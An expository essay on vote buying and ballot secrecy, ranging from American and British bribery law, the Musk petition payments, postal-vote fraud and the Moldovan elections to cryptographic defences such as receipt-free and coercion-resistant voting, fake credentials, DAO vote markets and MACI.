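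## Today's bans, and the return of proof through phones and postal votes

South African and Mexican brokers seldom knew how people had voted, and relied on voters' doubts that the ballot was secret. A camera phone or a ballot paper delivered by post can give a buyer real proof. Where that happens, secrecy does little to help enforce the ban on bribery, as in England before 1872.

### What the American statutes cover

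Two federal statutes deal with vote buying. Section 597 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), goes back to a 1925 law. It punishes anyone who pays or offers to pay a person to vote, to withhold a vote, or to vote for or against a candidate, and anyone who solicits or accepts the money. The maximum sentence for either is one year in prison, or two if the offence was wilful.

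Congress added the other law, now section 10307(c) of title 52, to the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Under that section, anyone who pays, offers to pay or accepts payment "either for registration to vote or for voting" faces up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It applies only when a candidate for federal office is on the ballot.

The British offence of bribery resembles the older American one. The texts differ in what they mention:

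| What the money is for | Section 597 (US) | Section 10307(c) (US) | Section 113 (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for a chosen candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turning out, whatever the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registering to vote | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Staying at home | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

The American penalties are therefore rather poorly suited to the secret ballot. The statute with the five-year sentence does not mention abstention, but parties in rural New York paid people not to vote once the ballot became secret.

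The Justice Department's manual for election prosecutors explains why section 10307(c) covers payments for turning out to vote. Citizens may choose not to vote, and those who do vote have a right not to have their ballots diluted by ballots obtained by bribery. Congress also did not want elections to be won by the candidate who paid the most voters.

The rule also makes prosecution easier, because a secret ballot hides the vote from the prosecutor as well as from the buyer. If the crime were paying for a particular choice, a defendant could say that he had only encouraged people to vote. Under section 10307(c), the prosecutor need not prove which candidate the money was meant to help, or that it changed the result. Courts have upheld convictions for payments to vote for a sheriff, a county judge and a school board member, because a federal candidate, sometimes an unopposed one, was on the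 same ballot.

The bribe can be anything with a monetary value, including liquor, food stamps and lottery chances. A free ride to the polls or paid time off work is legal, on the theory that it helps people who have already decided to vote. Britain's Parliament took the opposite view of rides in 1883. A campaign may also pay people for work, so a jury sometimes has to decide whether someone paid as a worker did any work. Judges once had to decide the same thing about the men who guarded flagpoles at Sandwich. In one modern case, a federal appeals court upheld a conviction because the jury could reasonably infer that the money was for votes.

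Groups may pay staff for each registration form they collect if state law permits it, but it is a crime for the collector to share that payment with the person who registers.

### The British offences

Under section 113 of Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983, a person commits bribery by paying, lending, offering or promising money, or by finding someone a job, to get a voter to vote or refrain from voting. A voter commits it by taking or agreeing to take such a reward. The section also covers rewards given after the election, which closes the loophole English candidates used in 1809 when they paid voters fourteen days later.

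Treating is still a separate offence. Jeremy Wright, answering a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2026), said that it requires a corrupt intent and does not apply to ordinary hospitality. Serving sandwiches at a campaign meeting is therefore legal, and a prosecutor has to prove the host's corrupt intent.

Section 66 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983* makes it an offence to try to find out inside a polling station how a voter there has voted, or to induce a voter to display a marked paper. The penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison. The ban on inducing a display applies to the person who asks, so a voter who shows her paper unprompted does not break it.

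Bans on vote buying are still hard to enforce because buyer and seller both want to keep the deal secret. The College of Policing's *Investigating electoral malpractice* tells forces to take no further action on unsubstantiated allegations from third parties. This saves police from chasing rumours spread by rival campaigns, but third parties are the people most likely to report such a deal. Prosecutors normally have one year from the offence to begin a case. Police need a civil court order to see the ballot papers, because an ordinary search warrant is not enough.

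### Musk's payments

Before the 2024 presidential election, Elon Musk tested how close a campaign can come to paying for votes. His political committee, America PAC, offered $1 million a day to registered voters in seven swing states who signed a petition supporting the First and Second Amendments. Business Standard's *Elon Musk likely broke law by giving voters $1 mn* mentions the offer in its account of the later Wisconsin case.

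Signers could vote for anybody or stay at home. But only registered voters could enter, and section 10307(c) covers payment for registering. Under the Justice Department's manual, the test is whether the giver meant to induce or reward an act that a person must perform to vote. Paying somebody who registered to enter fits that description, but somebody who was already registered was paid only for a signature. The Justice Department reportedly warned the committee that the offer might be illegal, but brought no charges before the election.

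Philadelphia's district attorney sued on a different ground, arguing that the scheme was an unlawful lottery. The committee's side answered that it had chosen the winners as spokespeople, not drawn them at random. The day before the election, a Pennsylvania judge let the payments continue, ruling that prosecutors had not shown a lottery. But the committee's defense created a new problem for Musk, because some signers thought they had been promised a fair chance of winning. One of them, an Arizona woman, sued for fraud, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed her case to proceed.

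Musk used the method again before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election on 1 April 2025. IBTimes UK's *Wisconsin Judge Dismisses Elon Musk Bribery Suit* (2026) reports that from 20 March, America PAC offered registered voters $100 for signing a petition against "activist judges" and another $100 for each person they referred. No federal office was on the ballot, so section 10307(c) did not apply. The question fell under state law, which forbids offering any amount of money to induce someone to vote.

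Musk then posted that a rally in Green Bay would be open only to people who had voted, and promised to hand over two cheques for $1 million each "in appreciation for you taking the time to vote", as quoted in CBS News' *Elon Musk won't face election bribery charges in Wisconsin, state prosecutor says* (2026). Within a day he replaced the post, opening the rally instead to people who had signed the petition and describing the money as payment for speaking on its behalf. He handed out the two cheques on 30 March.

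The state's attorney general, a Democrat, asked the courts to stop him, and they refused. In July 2026 the Wisconsin Elections Commission, which has three members from each party, voted 5 to 1 to refer two complaints to prosecutors. It found probable cause that the first post was an illegal offer. In August the special prosecutor, Tim Gruenke, also a Democrat, declined to bring charges. He called the case "a poorly worded statement that was corrected" and said that nobody had received anything for voting or promising to vote.

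The second reason is weaker than the first. Wisconsin's law covers offers, so a person can break it without paying anybody. But a jury would have had to find that Musk meant to bribe voters with a post he withdrew within a day, and Gruenke could reasonably doubt that it would.

The civil case also ended without a decision on bribery. On 18 November 2026 Judge Marc Hammer dismissed a suit by the Wisconsin Democracy Campaign and two voters because the plaintiffs could not show "a concrete enough injury" (Van Wagtendonk 2026, *Wisconsin Judge Dismisses Election Bribery Lawsuit Against Elon Musk*). Musk had not kept the two voters from voting, and the group had not shown that he had stopped its work. The English act of 1729 avoided this problem by letting any person sue a briber for £500. Without such a rule, a decision not to prosecute can leave nobody able to bring the case.

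The petition also shows how a campaign can pay people without seeing their ballots. A signature against "activist judges" is public and easy to check, and the people most willing to sign probably leaned towards Brad Schimel, the candidate Musk supported. Paying them kept the campaign in touch with likely supporters shortly before the vote. It is hard to say how many extra votes this produced. Musk and his groups spent at least $20 million, and Schimel lost by ten points.

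### Ballot photographs and free speech

Petition payments don't involve the voting booth, but a phone can record what happens inside it. A voter can photograph her marked ballot and send the picture to the buyer, who doesn't have to go near the polling station.

A photograph of a marked ballot is imperfect proof, because the voter can take it, tell an official that she has spoiled the paper, and mark a replacement as she likes. Suppose that a voter who tries this succeeds one time in five, and gets the bribe *b* only when she succeeds. An honest seller always gets the bribe but bears the $10 cost of voting against her wishes. She does at least as well by keeping the bargain if *b* − 10 ≥ 0.2*b*, so a bribe of $12.50 is enough, compared with $10 under open voting. A video that follows the paper into the box would remove the $2.50 difference.

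American states that had required ballot secrecy for a century began applying the rule to photographs. In 2014 New Hampshire amended its law to forbid voters to share a picture of a marked ballot, with a fine of up to $1,000. Leon Rideout, a state legislator, posted a picture of his ballot from that year's primary. Another voter, who disliked all the Senate candidates, wrote in his dead dog's name and posted a picture of the ballot on Facebook. They and a third man sued the secretary of state, William Gardner, after learning that the state was investigating them.

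In *Rideout v. Gardner*, New Hampshire defended its ban on sharing photographs of marked ballots by arguing that a voter who can publish proof of her vote can also sell it, or be forced to produce it. The federal appeals court for New England struck down the ban in 2016, though it accepted that preventing bribery and coercion was a legitimate aim. The state had received no complaint of either since at least 1976 and could not show that photographs had caused any. The ban also silenced people who only wanted to tell friends whom they supported, which is the kind of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly. If a briber asked for a photograph, the state could prosecute him for bribery. The Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal in 2017.

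Judge Kevin Castel reached the opposite result in New York in 2017, in *Silberberg v. Board of Elections*. The state's ban on showing a marked ballot dates from 1890, and he thought vote buying might now be rare because the ban worked. He reasoned that a state should not have to let bribery return to prove that it needs the rule. An appeals court had kept a similar ban in force in Michigan just before the 2016 election, partly because little time remained to change the rules, but Michigan agreed in 2019 to let voters photograph their own ballots.

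Castel's argument about evidence is stronger. Where secrecy has been effective, a court will rarely find recent cases of bribery. The New England court's alternative, prosecuting the briber, relies on a kind of law that English and American bribers evaded for generations, chiefly because nobody would testify.

The court's argument about whom the ban catches was stronger. Officials can easily find a picture that a voter posts publicly on Facebook, but a picture sent privately to a buyer and then deleted is much harder to find. New Hampshire was investigating a legislator and another voter, and neither had sold a vote. A ban still gives a worker an excuse to refuse a boss who wants proof of her vote, as Gladstone had argued, but the ban would help her more if officials kept cameras out of the booth.

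### Keeping phones out of the booth

In 2008 Italy, where parties had lent voters camera phones, banned phones and other devices that can record images from the voting booth. The presiding officer asks each voter to leave any such device on the table when she shows her identity document, and returns it after she has voted. Someone who breaks the rule faces three to six months' detention and a fine of €300 to €1,000.

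The Italian rule is easier to apply than a ban on sharing, because an official only has to notice a phone, not trace a message. It also avoids the American dispute over speech, since a voter can still tell everyone how she voted but cannot prove it. Its weakness is that the officer only asks for phones and does not search anybody, so a voter can keep a second phone in her pocket.

In 2017, Italy also added a numbered stub to ballot papers for parliamentary elections. When the voter comes out of the booth, the officer checks the number and tears off the stub before the paper goes into the box. This stops chain voting without leaving a number on the paper.

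Germany and South Korea forbid photography in the voting booth but not phones. A German official must turn away a voter who has evidently taken a picture there. Because the voter can then ask for a new ballot paper and vote again, the first photograph is worthless to a vote buyer.

British law is less clear. The Local Government Association's *Changes to postal vote handling and absent vote secrecy* advises that photographing ballot papers in a polling station is an offence, but Section 66 does not mention photographs. It forbids anyone to pass on information obtained in a polling station about how a voter there has voted, or about the number on the back of the voter's ballot paper. Read literally, that could cover a voter who sends a friend a picture of her own ballot, but the section seems to be aimed at people who find out somebody else's vote.

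### Voting by post

A postal voter has no booth, and no official sees who is in the room. The buyer can sit beside her while she marks the ballot, watch her sign the envelope, then seal and post it himself. This is better proof than a photograph, because a voter who photographs her marked ballot in a booth can still ask for a replacement. In the bribery model *q* is 1, as it was when English clerks wrote down every vote.

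According to *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (Crimmins, Rhea and Halderman, 2021), 43% of American voters cast ballots by mail in 2020, twice the share four years earlier. At least 34 states let anyone vote by mail without giving a reason, and seven sent every voter a ballot.

They also point out that a postal system can be receipt-free and still fail to protect a voter. If she votes alone and posts her ballot, she may have no way to prove her choice afterwards. But a buyer who makes her hand over the marked ballot and signed envelope does not need a receipt. They class this as a failure of coercion resistance, the stronger property that lets a voter appear to obey while casting her own vote.

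American court records contain several abuses of this kind. The Justice Department's manual describes a defendant who got people to sign their absentee ballot forms and then told them how to mark the ballots, in some cases without naming the candidates. In another case, people obtained and cast ballots for poor voters who knew nothing about it. Those votes were stolen rather than bought, so the voters committed no crime, as they would have if they had consented to sell them. Postal voting leaves prosecutors more evidence than voting at a polling station does. A bought postal vote can involve four mailings, from the application to the returned ballot. Where state law treats vote buying as bribery, each mailing that furthers the scheme can support a federal charge, even without a federal candidate on the ballot.

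The best-known recent case is the 2018 election for North Carolina's Ninth Congressional District, in which the Republican candidate, Mark Harris, led by 905 votes. An operative working for his campaign had paid people to collect absentee ballots from voters' homes, which state law forbade. In Bladen County, Harris won about 61% of the postal vote, although registered Republicans had returned only about 19% of those ballots. The state elections board refused to certify the result and ordered a new election.

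In England, a judge set aside the 2004 council election results in two Birmingham wards because of widespread postal fraud that he said "would disgrace a banana republic". Cases like these show that the method works and can decide a close contest. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because investigators noticed them through odd totals or complaints about missing ballots, and a quiet sale between two willing people produces neither.

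Parliament responded with the Elections Act 2022. Section 66 now also forbids anyone to try to find out how a postal voter is voting when she is about to mark her paper, is marking it or has just marked it. The only exceptions are for proxies and opinion polls. A husband who watches his wife fill in her postal vote at home seems to break the law, but the offence would probably go unreported.

Since December 2023, under section 112A of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, it has also been a corrupt practice for a political campaigner to handle another person's postal vote. Close relatives, carers and postal workers are exempt, and so is a campaigner who was not dishonestly trying to promote a result. Other people may still help, within limits. Lambeth Council's *Voter ID and Elections Act 2022* explains that one person may hand in up to five postal packs at a polling station besides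 their own. These rules make it riskier for a party to collect votes in bulk, as a buyer would have to do to change most elections. They do little to stop a buyer who watches the voter seal the envelope and lets her post it.

Sweden has a different remedy. A person who has voted in advance can vote again at her polling station on election day, which cancels the earlier vote. A buyer who watched the first vote cannot be sure it will count unless he also keeps her away from the polling station.

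### Moldova, 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Moldova, a former Soviet republic, held a presidential election and a referendum on writing the goal of European Union membership into its constitution. Ilan Shor, a businessman convicted in Moldova over the theft of about $1 billion from the country's banks, ran a campaign from Moscow against membership. He openly offered on social media to pay people who registered with his campaign and persuaded others to vote "no".

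Moldovan police described an organisation that operated largely by phone. Recruits signed up through the messaging service Telegram and received their money in accounts at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under Western sanctions. Police said that more than 130,000 people had received about $15 million in September, roughly $115 each. They later put the total for September and October at $39 million. President Maia Sandu, who supported membership, said that criminal groups had tried to buy 300,000 votes.

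The police figures count people who received money but don't establish how they voted. Some of the money paid for campaigning, and many recipients may have opposed membership anyway. Others seem to have expected payment simply for going to the polls. At a polling station for people from Transnistria, a breakaway region, a BBC team heard a woman who had just voted ask an election monitor where she would get her money. She complained that the man who had sent her was no longer answering his phone, and she had no way to make him pay.

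Even a small influence on voters could have decided the referendum. The "yes" side won with 50.35%, a margin of about 10,500 votes out of roughly 1.5 million. The measure would have failed if another 5,300 people, about 4% of the number who police said had taken money, had switched from "yes" to "no". Sandu won the presidential run-off two weeks later with about 55%.

The payments continued before the parliamentary election of September 2025, and some were for posting on social media. An undercover BBC reporter joined a network that offered about $170 a month to people who would post pro-Russian and anti-government messages on TikTok and Facebook. The organisers could read each post and count its views, so they did not need to know how anybody voted. Sandu, who was leading one side of the contest, said that Russia was spending hundreds of millions of euros to buy hundreds of thousands of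 votes. Nobody outside the government has been able to confirm a sum that large, and Russia denied interfering.

The Moldovan authorities pursued the organisers and their money as well as the voters. In August 2025 a court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, the governor of the Gagauzia region and an ally of Shor, to seven years in prison for channelling illegal funds to his banned party. Police carried out hundreds of searches. Two days before the vote, the election commission excluded a pro-Russian party, Heart of Moldova, after a court restricted its activities over allegations that included vote buying and illegal financing. Supporters saw this as timely enforcement of the law, while opponents objected that the party had lost its place on the ballot before a full trial. Sandu's party won just over 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats.

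## Electronic voting without receipts, 1994 to 2026

Early designers of electronic voting deliberately gave each voter a receipt as evidence that her own vote had reached the count. Observers can watch a ballot box, but they cannot watch a vote inside a computer, where a fault or an intruder could change thousands of votes without leaving a trace. If the receipt also showed whom the voter had chosen, she could use it, like a photograph of a marked ballot, to sell her vote.

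*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) calls a voting system end-to-end verifiable if it allows three checks. A voter should be able to confirm that the system recorded her choice correctly and that it collected her vote, and anyone should be able to confirm that the total includes every collected vote. Like Rokkan in 1961, Bernhard and colleagues also want voters to be unable to prove their choices to anyone, "even if they wish to do so".

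### When encryption gives a receipt

Encrypting the votes seems an easy way to meet both demands. The system posts each encrypted ballot beside the voter's name on a public list called a bulletin board, where she can see that hers is there but nobody else can read it. After the polls close, several trustees take turns shuffling the ballots, and each removes one layer of encryption. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) compares the layers to the skins of an onion. The last trustee publishes the readable votes without names. The trustees can trace a vote only if all of them collude.

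A system like this has ballot privacy, the weakest of the three properties that researchers distinguish. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) describes a test for it. Suppose Anna votes for X and Ben for Y in one election, and they swap votes in another. The system has ballot privacy if an outsider cannot tell the two elections apart.

Encryption still lets a voter sell her vote, because her computer uses a random number to encrypt it, and anyone who learns that number can check how she voted. *Secrecy and Verifiability* gives an example small enough to work by hand. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and the election authority has published the numbers 5 and 8. A voter who wants candidate 2 picks the random number 3. She works out 5³, which leaves 10, and 5² × 8³, which leaves 12, then posts the pair (10, 12). With numbers hundreds of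 digits long, an outsider could not work out her choice from the pair.

If the voter tells a buyer that her random number was 3, he can repeat the calculation for each candidate. Candidate 1 gives (10, 7) and candidate 2 gives (10, 12). The second pair is the one on the board, so he knows she voted for candidate 2. She cannot lie about the number, because 3 is the only one from 0 to 21 that produces the 10. In the simple bribery model, *q* is 1. The buyer could instead give her a ready-made encrypted ballot and look for it on the board.

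### Receipt-freeness

Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, found that all earlier verifiable voting systems let voters carry away proof of how they had voted. These systems removed what the two researchers called the "plausible deniability" that a voting booth gives people. Tuinstra and Benaloh introduced receipt-freeness, the property of giving voters no such proof. Niemi and Renvall arrived at the same idea independently.

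Receipt-freeness was hard to achieve. Other cryptographers later showed that Tuinstra and Benaloh's own scheme lacked it, and another designer, Okamoto, found the same fault in his scheme. For about ten years many designers did without receipts and concentrated on proving that the count was honest. In 2004 the cryptographer David Chaum, who had invented the layered shuffle, designed a receipt that a buyer cannot read.

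In Chaum's Votegrity system, as Ali and Murray describe it, the voter chooses a candidate on a screen and the machine prints two strips of paper covered in dots. The dots spell out the candidate's name when one strip lies over the other, but either strip alone looks random. The voter checks the name and picks one strip to keep, and the machine shreds the other. Her strip also carries encrypted data from which the trustees can rebuild the vote. Later she compares the strip with its image on the election website. A buyer who looks at her strip sees only random dots.

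Software that altered votes would have to tamper with one strip without knowing which one the voter would keep, so about half the time she would take the evidence home. But this protects the election only if people check their strips, and Ali and Murray report that very few did so in trials. If one voter in fifty checked, each altered vote would have about a 1% chance of being exposed. Software that altered ten votes would probably escape detection, but if it altered 500, its chance of escaping would be below 1%.

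### Coercion resistance

A receipt-free system can still leave a voter open to pressure. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson 2013, first published in 2005) describes three ways a buyer can apply it. If the system shows who has voted, he can pay a voter to abstain and check that she did. He can make her submit randomly composed ballot material, so that even she may not know which candidate she is voting for. In a strongly Democratic district, this would reduce the Democratic vote on average. Or he can take her secret voting key, test that it works, and vote in her place. Buying a voter's credentials does not require a computer. Bernhard and colleagues mention an election in the Dominican Republic in which voters openly sold theirs.

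Coercion resistance is the stronger property, and a system that has it must defeat all three methods. A receipt-free system fails if each voter signs her encrypted ballot, because the signatures show who took part. Strictly speaking, an ordinary polling station fails too, since anybody can see who goes in.

Küsters and Truderung (2018), in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, call a protocol coercion-resistant if a coerced voter, whatever her instructions, can act differently and cast the vote she wants. The coercer must be unable to tell, from everything he can observe, whether she obeyed.

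*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) uses a version of this definition that includes a number, δ, which limits how much more likely the coercer is to conclude that the voter obeyed when she did than when she didn't. In the bribery model, a buyer who pays only when he concludes that the voter complied must offer at least *c*/δ, where *c* is her dislike of voting his way. If *c* is $10 and δ is 0.1, he must offer at least $100, and if δ is zero, no bribe is large enough.

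### A real credential and a fake one

Juels and colleagues also proposed a way to achieve coercion resistance. Each voter receives a credential, a long secret number that entitles her to vote, over a channel nobody else can tap. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy of the credential beside her name on the voter roll.

To vote, Anna encrypts her choice and her credential and posts them anonymously. After the polls close, the talliers shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the roll, using a method that reveals only whether two credentials match. They count the ballots whose credentials match one on the roll and drop the others.

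Suppose a buyer offers Anna $30 for her credential. She gives him a made-up number instead. He can vote with it, and the system accepts his ballot like any other. The talliers will discard it, but only after the shuffle, when nobody can tell whose ballot it was. Anna later votes with her real credential. The buyer cannot catch her by watching for a second vote, because all the ballots are anonymous.

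Offering more money does not help the buyer. If Anna values keeping her vote at $10, selling her real credential for $30 leaves her $20 better off, while selling a fake one leaves her $30 better off. At $300, she still gains $10 more by selling the fake. A seller who feels bound by her word might hand over the real one anyway.

The system works only if other people cast fake ballots too. The number of discarded ballots is public, so if Anna's buyer cast the only fake one, he will see that one ballot was discarded and know that she cheated him. The original method also compares pairs of credentials, and the work grows with the square of the number of voters. An election with a million voters would need about a million times as much work as one with a thousand. Juels and colleagues said the method was practical only for small elections.

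### Making the credential in a booth

Registration is the weak point, because a coercer who controls Anna's phone could watch the real credential arrive. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) moves this step into a privacy booth at the registration office, where she may not bring any device. But a dishonest registrar could then give Anna only fake credentials and keep the real one, and she would have no computer to check them with.

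They solve it by having Anna watch the order in which a kiosk prints codes. For a real credential, the kiosk first prints one code, which commits it to an answer. Anna then picks an envelope at random from a stack and scans the number on it. The kiosk prints two more codes that must fit both the first code and her envelope. A dishonest kiosk could prepare codes to fit one envelope, but it could not predict which one she would pick.

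For a fake credential, Anna scans the envelope first and the kiosk prints all the codes at once. Because the kiosk already has her number, it can forge a proof that passes every mathematical test. The two finished papers look alike, and any device will accept both. They differ only in the order of printing, which Anna saw and the buyer didn't. She marks the envelopes with a pen to tell them apart at home.

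The booth hides which of Anna's credentials is real, and she can use the real one in many later elections. She can make as many fakes as she has time for, and may sell them. But a recording of the printing would show which credential was real, so the booth needs a ban on phones like the one in Italian polling booths.

### A trial in Boston

In an early trial with 41 doctoral students, 42.5% of participants graded the system B or better for usability. Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, then tested it on 150 people passing through a suburban park in Boston, randomly assigning them to five groups of 30. One group learned only about real credentials, and the other four also learned about fake ones.

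Of those 120, 96% understood what the fake credentials were for, and 92 people made at least one. When the researchers asked these 92 to vote with their real credential, 83 did so. Of the other nine, one had thrown the real credential away by mistake, and eight did not use it although they had marked their envelopes properly. Overall, 83% of the 150 registered, activated a credential and voted correctly without help. In an earlier study, the success rates for three other verifiable voting systems were 50% to 60%.

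In a real election, anyone who made one of the nine mistakes would lose her vote and never find out. The system cannot warn her that she is using a fake credential, because a coercer standing beside her would see the warning too. If 53% of voters made fake credentials, the share who said they would in a real election, and one in ten of them used the wrong one, about 5% of all votes would be lost. By comparison, only about 6% of people in the South African survey had received an offer for their vote. The people in Boston also voted within minutes of making their credentials, while real voters might have to remember for years which envelope was which.

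The trial also tested whether people would notice a dishonest kiosk. Two groups used one that secretly issued only fakes. In one group, 10% of people complained to the staff. In the other, which had watched a video about what a hacked kiosk might do, 47% complained. Even at the lower rate, a kiosk that cheated 50 people would have only about a 0.5% chance of drawing no complaints. None of the 90 people with honest kiosks complained to the staff, so officials would have good reason to take a complaint seriously.

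About a quarter of the participants said that they or somebody they knew had experienced coercion or vote buying. They named relatives most often, and several described husbands or wives who had watched them vote. These answers do not show how common coercion is, since two people may have reported the same case. They do count against a simpler remedy used in Estonia, where people who vote online can vote again later and only the last vote counts, because a husband can keep his wife's phone until the polls close or make her vote just before they do.

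*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* finds weaknesses in Loki, a recent online voting protocol, and argues that voters need a secret agreed beforehand to resist last-minute coercion. A real credential is such a secret. Anna can use it on the first day and then use the fake in front of her husband at the last minute. But Merino (2025) acknowledges in *Votegral*, a doctoral thesis on the Boston system, that there is still little evidence on how well people can use fake credentials.

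### Patterns in the published ballots

Many verifiable systems publish every ballot without a name so that anyone can repeat the count. If the ballot is long, a vote buyer may be able to use this record to once again confirm how someone voted. Jamroga and colleagues call this an "Italian" or "signature" attack, and it is also known as pattern voting.

Suppose that voters rank ten candidates. A buyer tells each seller to put his candidate first and the other nine in a particular order. There are 362,880 such orders, enough to give a different one to every seller in a city. After the election he searches the published ballots for each order. If one is missing, the seller did not vote as instructed. At Geelong in 1856 a buyer would have had only 42 patterns to give out.

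Ballots that allow write-in votes are even easier to mark. Juels and colleagues point out that a coercer can tell a voter to write in a meaningless string of letters. If the string appears in the results, he knows that she obeyed and that her vote was wasted.

Published totals can also reveal that a voter disobeyed a coercer. A coercer who supports A can order B's supporters to vote for X, whom almost nobody likes. If X gets no votes, all of them disobeyed. Küsters and Truderung exclude such results from their guarantee, since a voter who disobeys can go undetected only if somebody else votes for X.

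One remedy is to add up the votes while they are still encrypted. In the example with remainders, suppose a second voter chooses candidate 1 and posts the pair (20, 11). Multiplying this by the first voter's (10, 12), term by term, and taking remainders gives (16, 17), which the authority can decrypt to 3, the sum of the two choices. Real systems encrypt a 1 or a 0 for each candidate, so that each sum is a candidate's total. According to Jamroga and colleagues, this method takes a lot of computing for complex ballots and may still reveal some information.

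They propose opening ballots in random order and stopping once the winner is almost certain. If the contest is not too close, many ballots stay sealed. A voter who disobeyed can say that the ballot her coercer wanted must be among those still sealed.

Opening only a sample of the ballots protects people from threats better than it prevents vote selling. Suppose the talliers open 30% of the ballots. A coercer who punished everyone whose prescribed pattern was missing would punish 70% of those who had obeyed. But a buyer can promise to pay only if the pattern appears. If a voter would need a certain $10 to vote as the buyer wants, the buyer must offer about $33. He pays it 30% of the time, so the vote still costs him about $10 on average. The seller bears the risk of not being paid, and some will refuse, but an unscrupulous party might find plenty who accept.

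### Is perfect coercion resistance already lost?

In 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. A voter who needs software to check a cryptographic proof has to trust the software. In *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, Gat (2026) accepts weaker protection against coercion for a system that people can check with simple arithmetic. He argues that absolute coercion resistance is already lost, because voters can prove how they voted with smartphones and postal ballots. He cites a former Israeli minister who posted a video of her husband voting and said that she had made him film it. He also argues that a vote-buying operation large enough to matter will become public, so the authorities can respond.

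His second argument is doubtful. The bribery at Sandwich in 1880 came to light only after the election, and in Moldova publicity did not stop the payments.

The first argument is right that phones and postal votes already weaken ballot secrecy, but receipts could still do further harm. Many people still vote in booths, where a photograph is imperfect proof of how they voted. Giving every voter a readable receipt would remove that small uncertainty for vote buyers.

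Gat's own design does not go that far. A transparent lottery machine draws a number for each voter, and she then chooses a candidate. Her receipt lists every candidate, with her own number beside her choice and numbers from earlier votes beside the others. The authority publishes the full list of numbers and choices, so she can find her vote, but anyone else who sees the receipt cannot tell which number is hers.

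Because the machine draws the number first, a coercer can base his instructions on it. Gat acknowledges this but accepts it because drawing the number first makes it harder for the system to cheat. With two candidates, the coercer might tell a voter to vote for A if the number is even and for B if it is odd. A supporter of B who always voted for B would get an even number half the time, and half of those receipts would have an odd number beside A. No obedient voter could have such a receipt, so the coercer would catch her one time in four. He can therefore cancel out many of his opponents' votes without learning how any of them voted.

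### Paying by smart contract

Some votes today have neither secrecy nor a ban on vote buying to protect them. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on it that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, are groups that use smart contracts to manage shared funds. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) explains that a member's voting power usually depends on how many of the group's tokens she controls. Members vote either on the blockchain or through an outside service that checks their holdings.

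Where votes are public, a buyer can put money in a smart contract that pays anyone who votes for his proposal. This prevents the buyer and seller from cheating each other, which both could do in Stokes's model. The seller is paid only after her vote is recorded, and the buyer cannot keep the money because the contract already holds it. The Roman *sequestres* also held the money for both sides, but people had to trust them.

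Ari Juels, one of the three who had defined coercion resistance, warned of this with Philip Daian, Tyler Kell and Ian Miers in a 2018 essay that *DAO Decentralization* (2023) cites. The practice is now open, and *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) mentions active marketplaces such as Votium. It suggests that buying votes in a DAO may well be legal, as it increasingly is for shareholders' votes. It adds that buyers could, in principle, keep the payments confidential. This would let them hide a campaign that other members might organise against.

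Votes in a DAO can be very cheap to buy. Suppose 100,000 people hold 100 tokens each, and a buyer proposes to pay himself $1 million from the shared fund. Each member would lose $10 if the proposal passed. But if her vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, selling it costs her about a cent on average. The buyer can offer $1 each to 50,001 people and take $1 million for about $50,000. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, makes the same point about small holders and notes that a buyer can obtain voting rights without acquiring the tokens. He also avoids the deposit that an ordinary lending service would require to lend him the tokens.

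Votes are harder to hide in a DAO than in an ordinary election because members have different voting weights. If five members hold 1,000, 400, 150, 60 and 25 tokens and the published total in favour is 1,085, only the members with 1,000, 60 and 25 can have voted for the proposal. The total reveals all five votes even if the ballots are secret. With thousands of members, many combinations would fit the total, but the votes of a few very large holders could often still be worked out.

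*B-Privacy* (2025), a paper on privacy in weighted voting, cites a 2025 plan by the company Shutter Network to keep DAO votes encrypted permanently. The company's earlier system decrypted votes when voting closed, so a buyer could check a vote before paying for it. Permanent encryption prevents this, but a member who can reveal the random number used to encrypt her ballot still has a receipt.

DAO members can also lend their voting power to a delegate. Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues (2025) found in *Kite* that DAO systems with private voting still made delegation public, so a buyer could pay members to delegate to him and check that they had. Their system shows that a member has delegated her vote but hides the delegate's name, and the delegate does not learn who chose him.

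### MACI and its coordinator

In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed another defence, Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI). It lets a voter show a buyer a genuine vote that will not count. Each voter registers a key and signs her messages with it. She encrypts every message so that only one person, the coordinator, can read it, and posts it on the blockchain. A message can contain a vote, a replacement key, or both.

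Suppose that Maya registers a key and then sends a message replacing it with a second. A buyer later asks her to vote for his proposal and prove it. She signs a vote with the first key, posts it, and shows him what the message contains. He can confirm that the message is on the blockchain, but he cannot tell that the key was already out of date, because the message that replaced it looks like all the other encrypted messages. Maya then votes against the proposal with her second key, having used the old one as a fake credential.

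When voting ends, the coordinator decrypts the messages, applies the key changes, discards votes signed with outdated keys, and publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof that the count followed the rules. The proof does not reveal any vote. The coordinator cannot produce a valid proof for an altered result or hide a message that is already on the blockchain.

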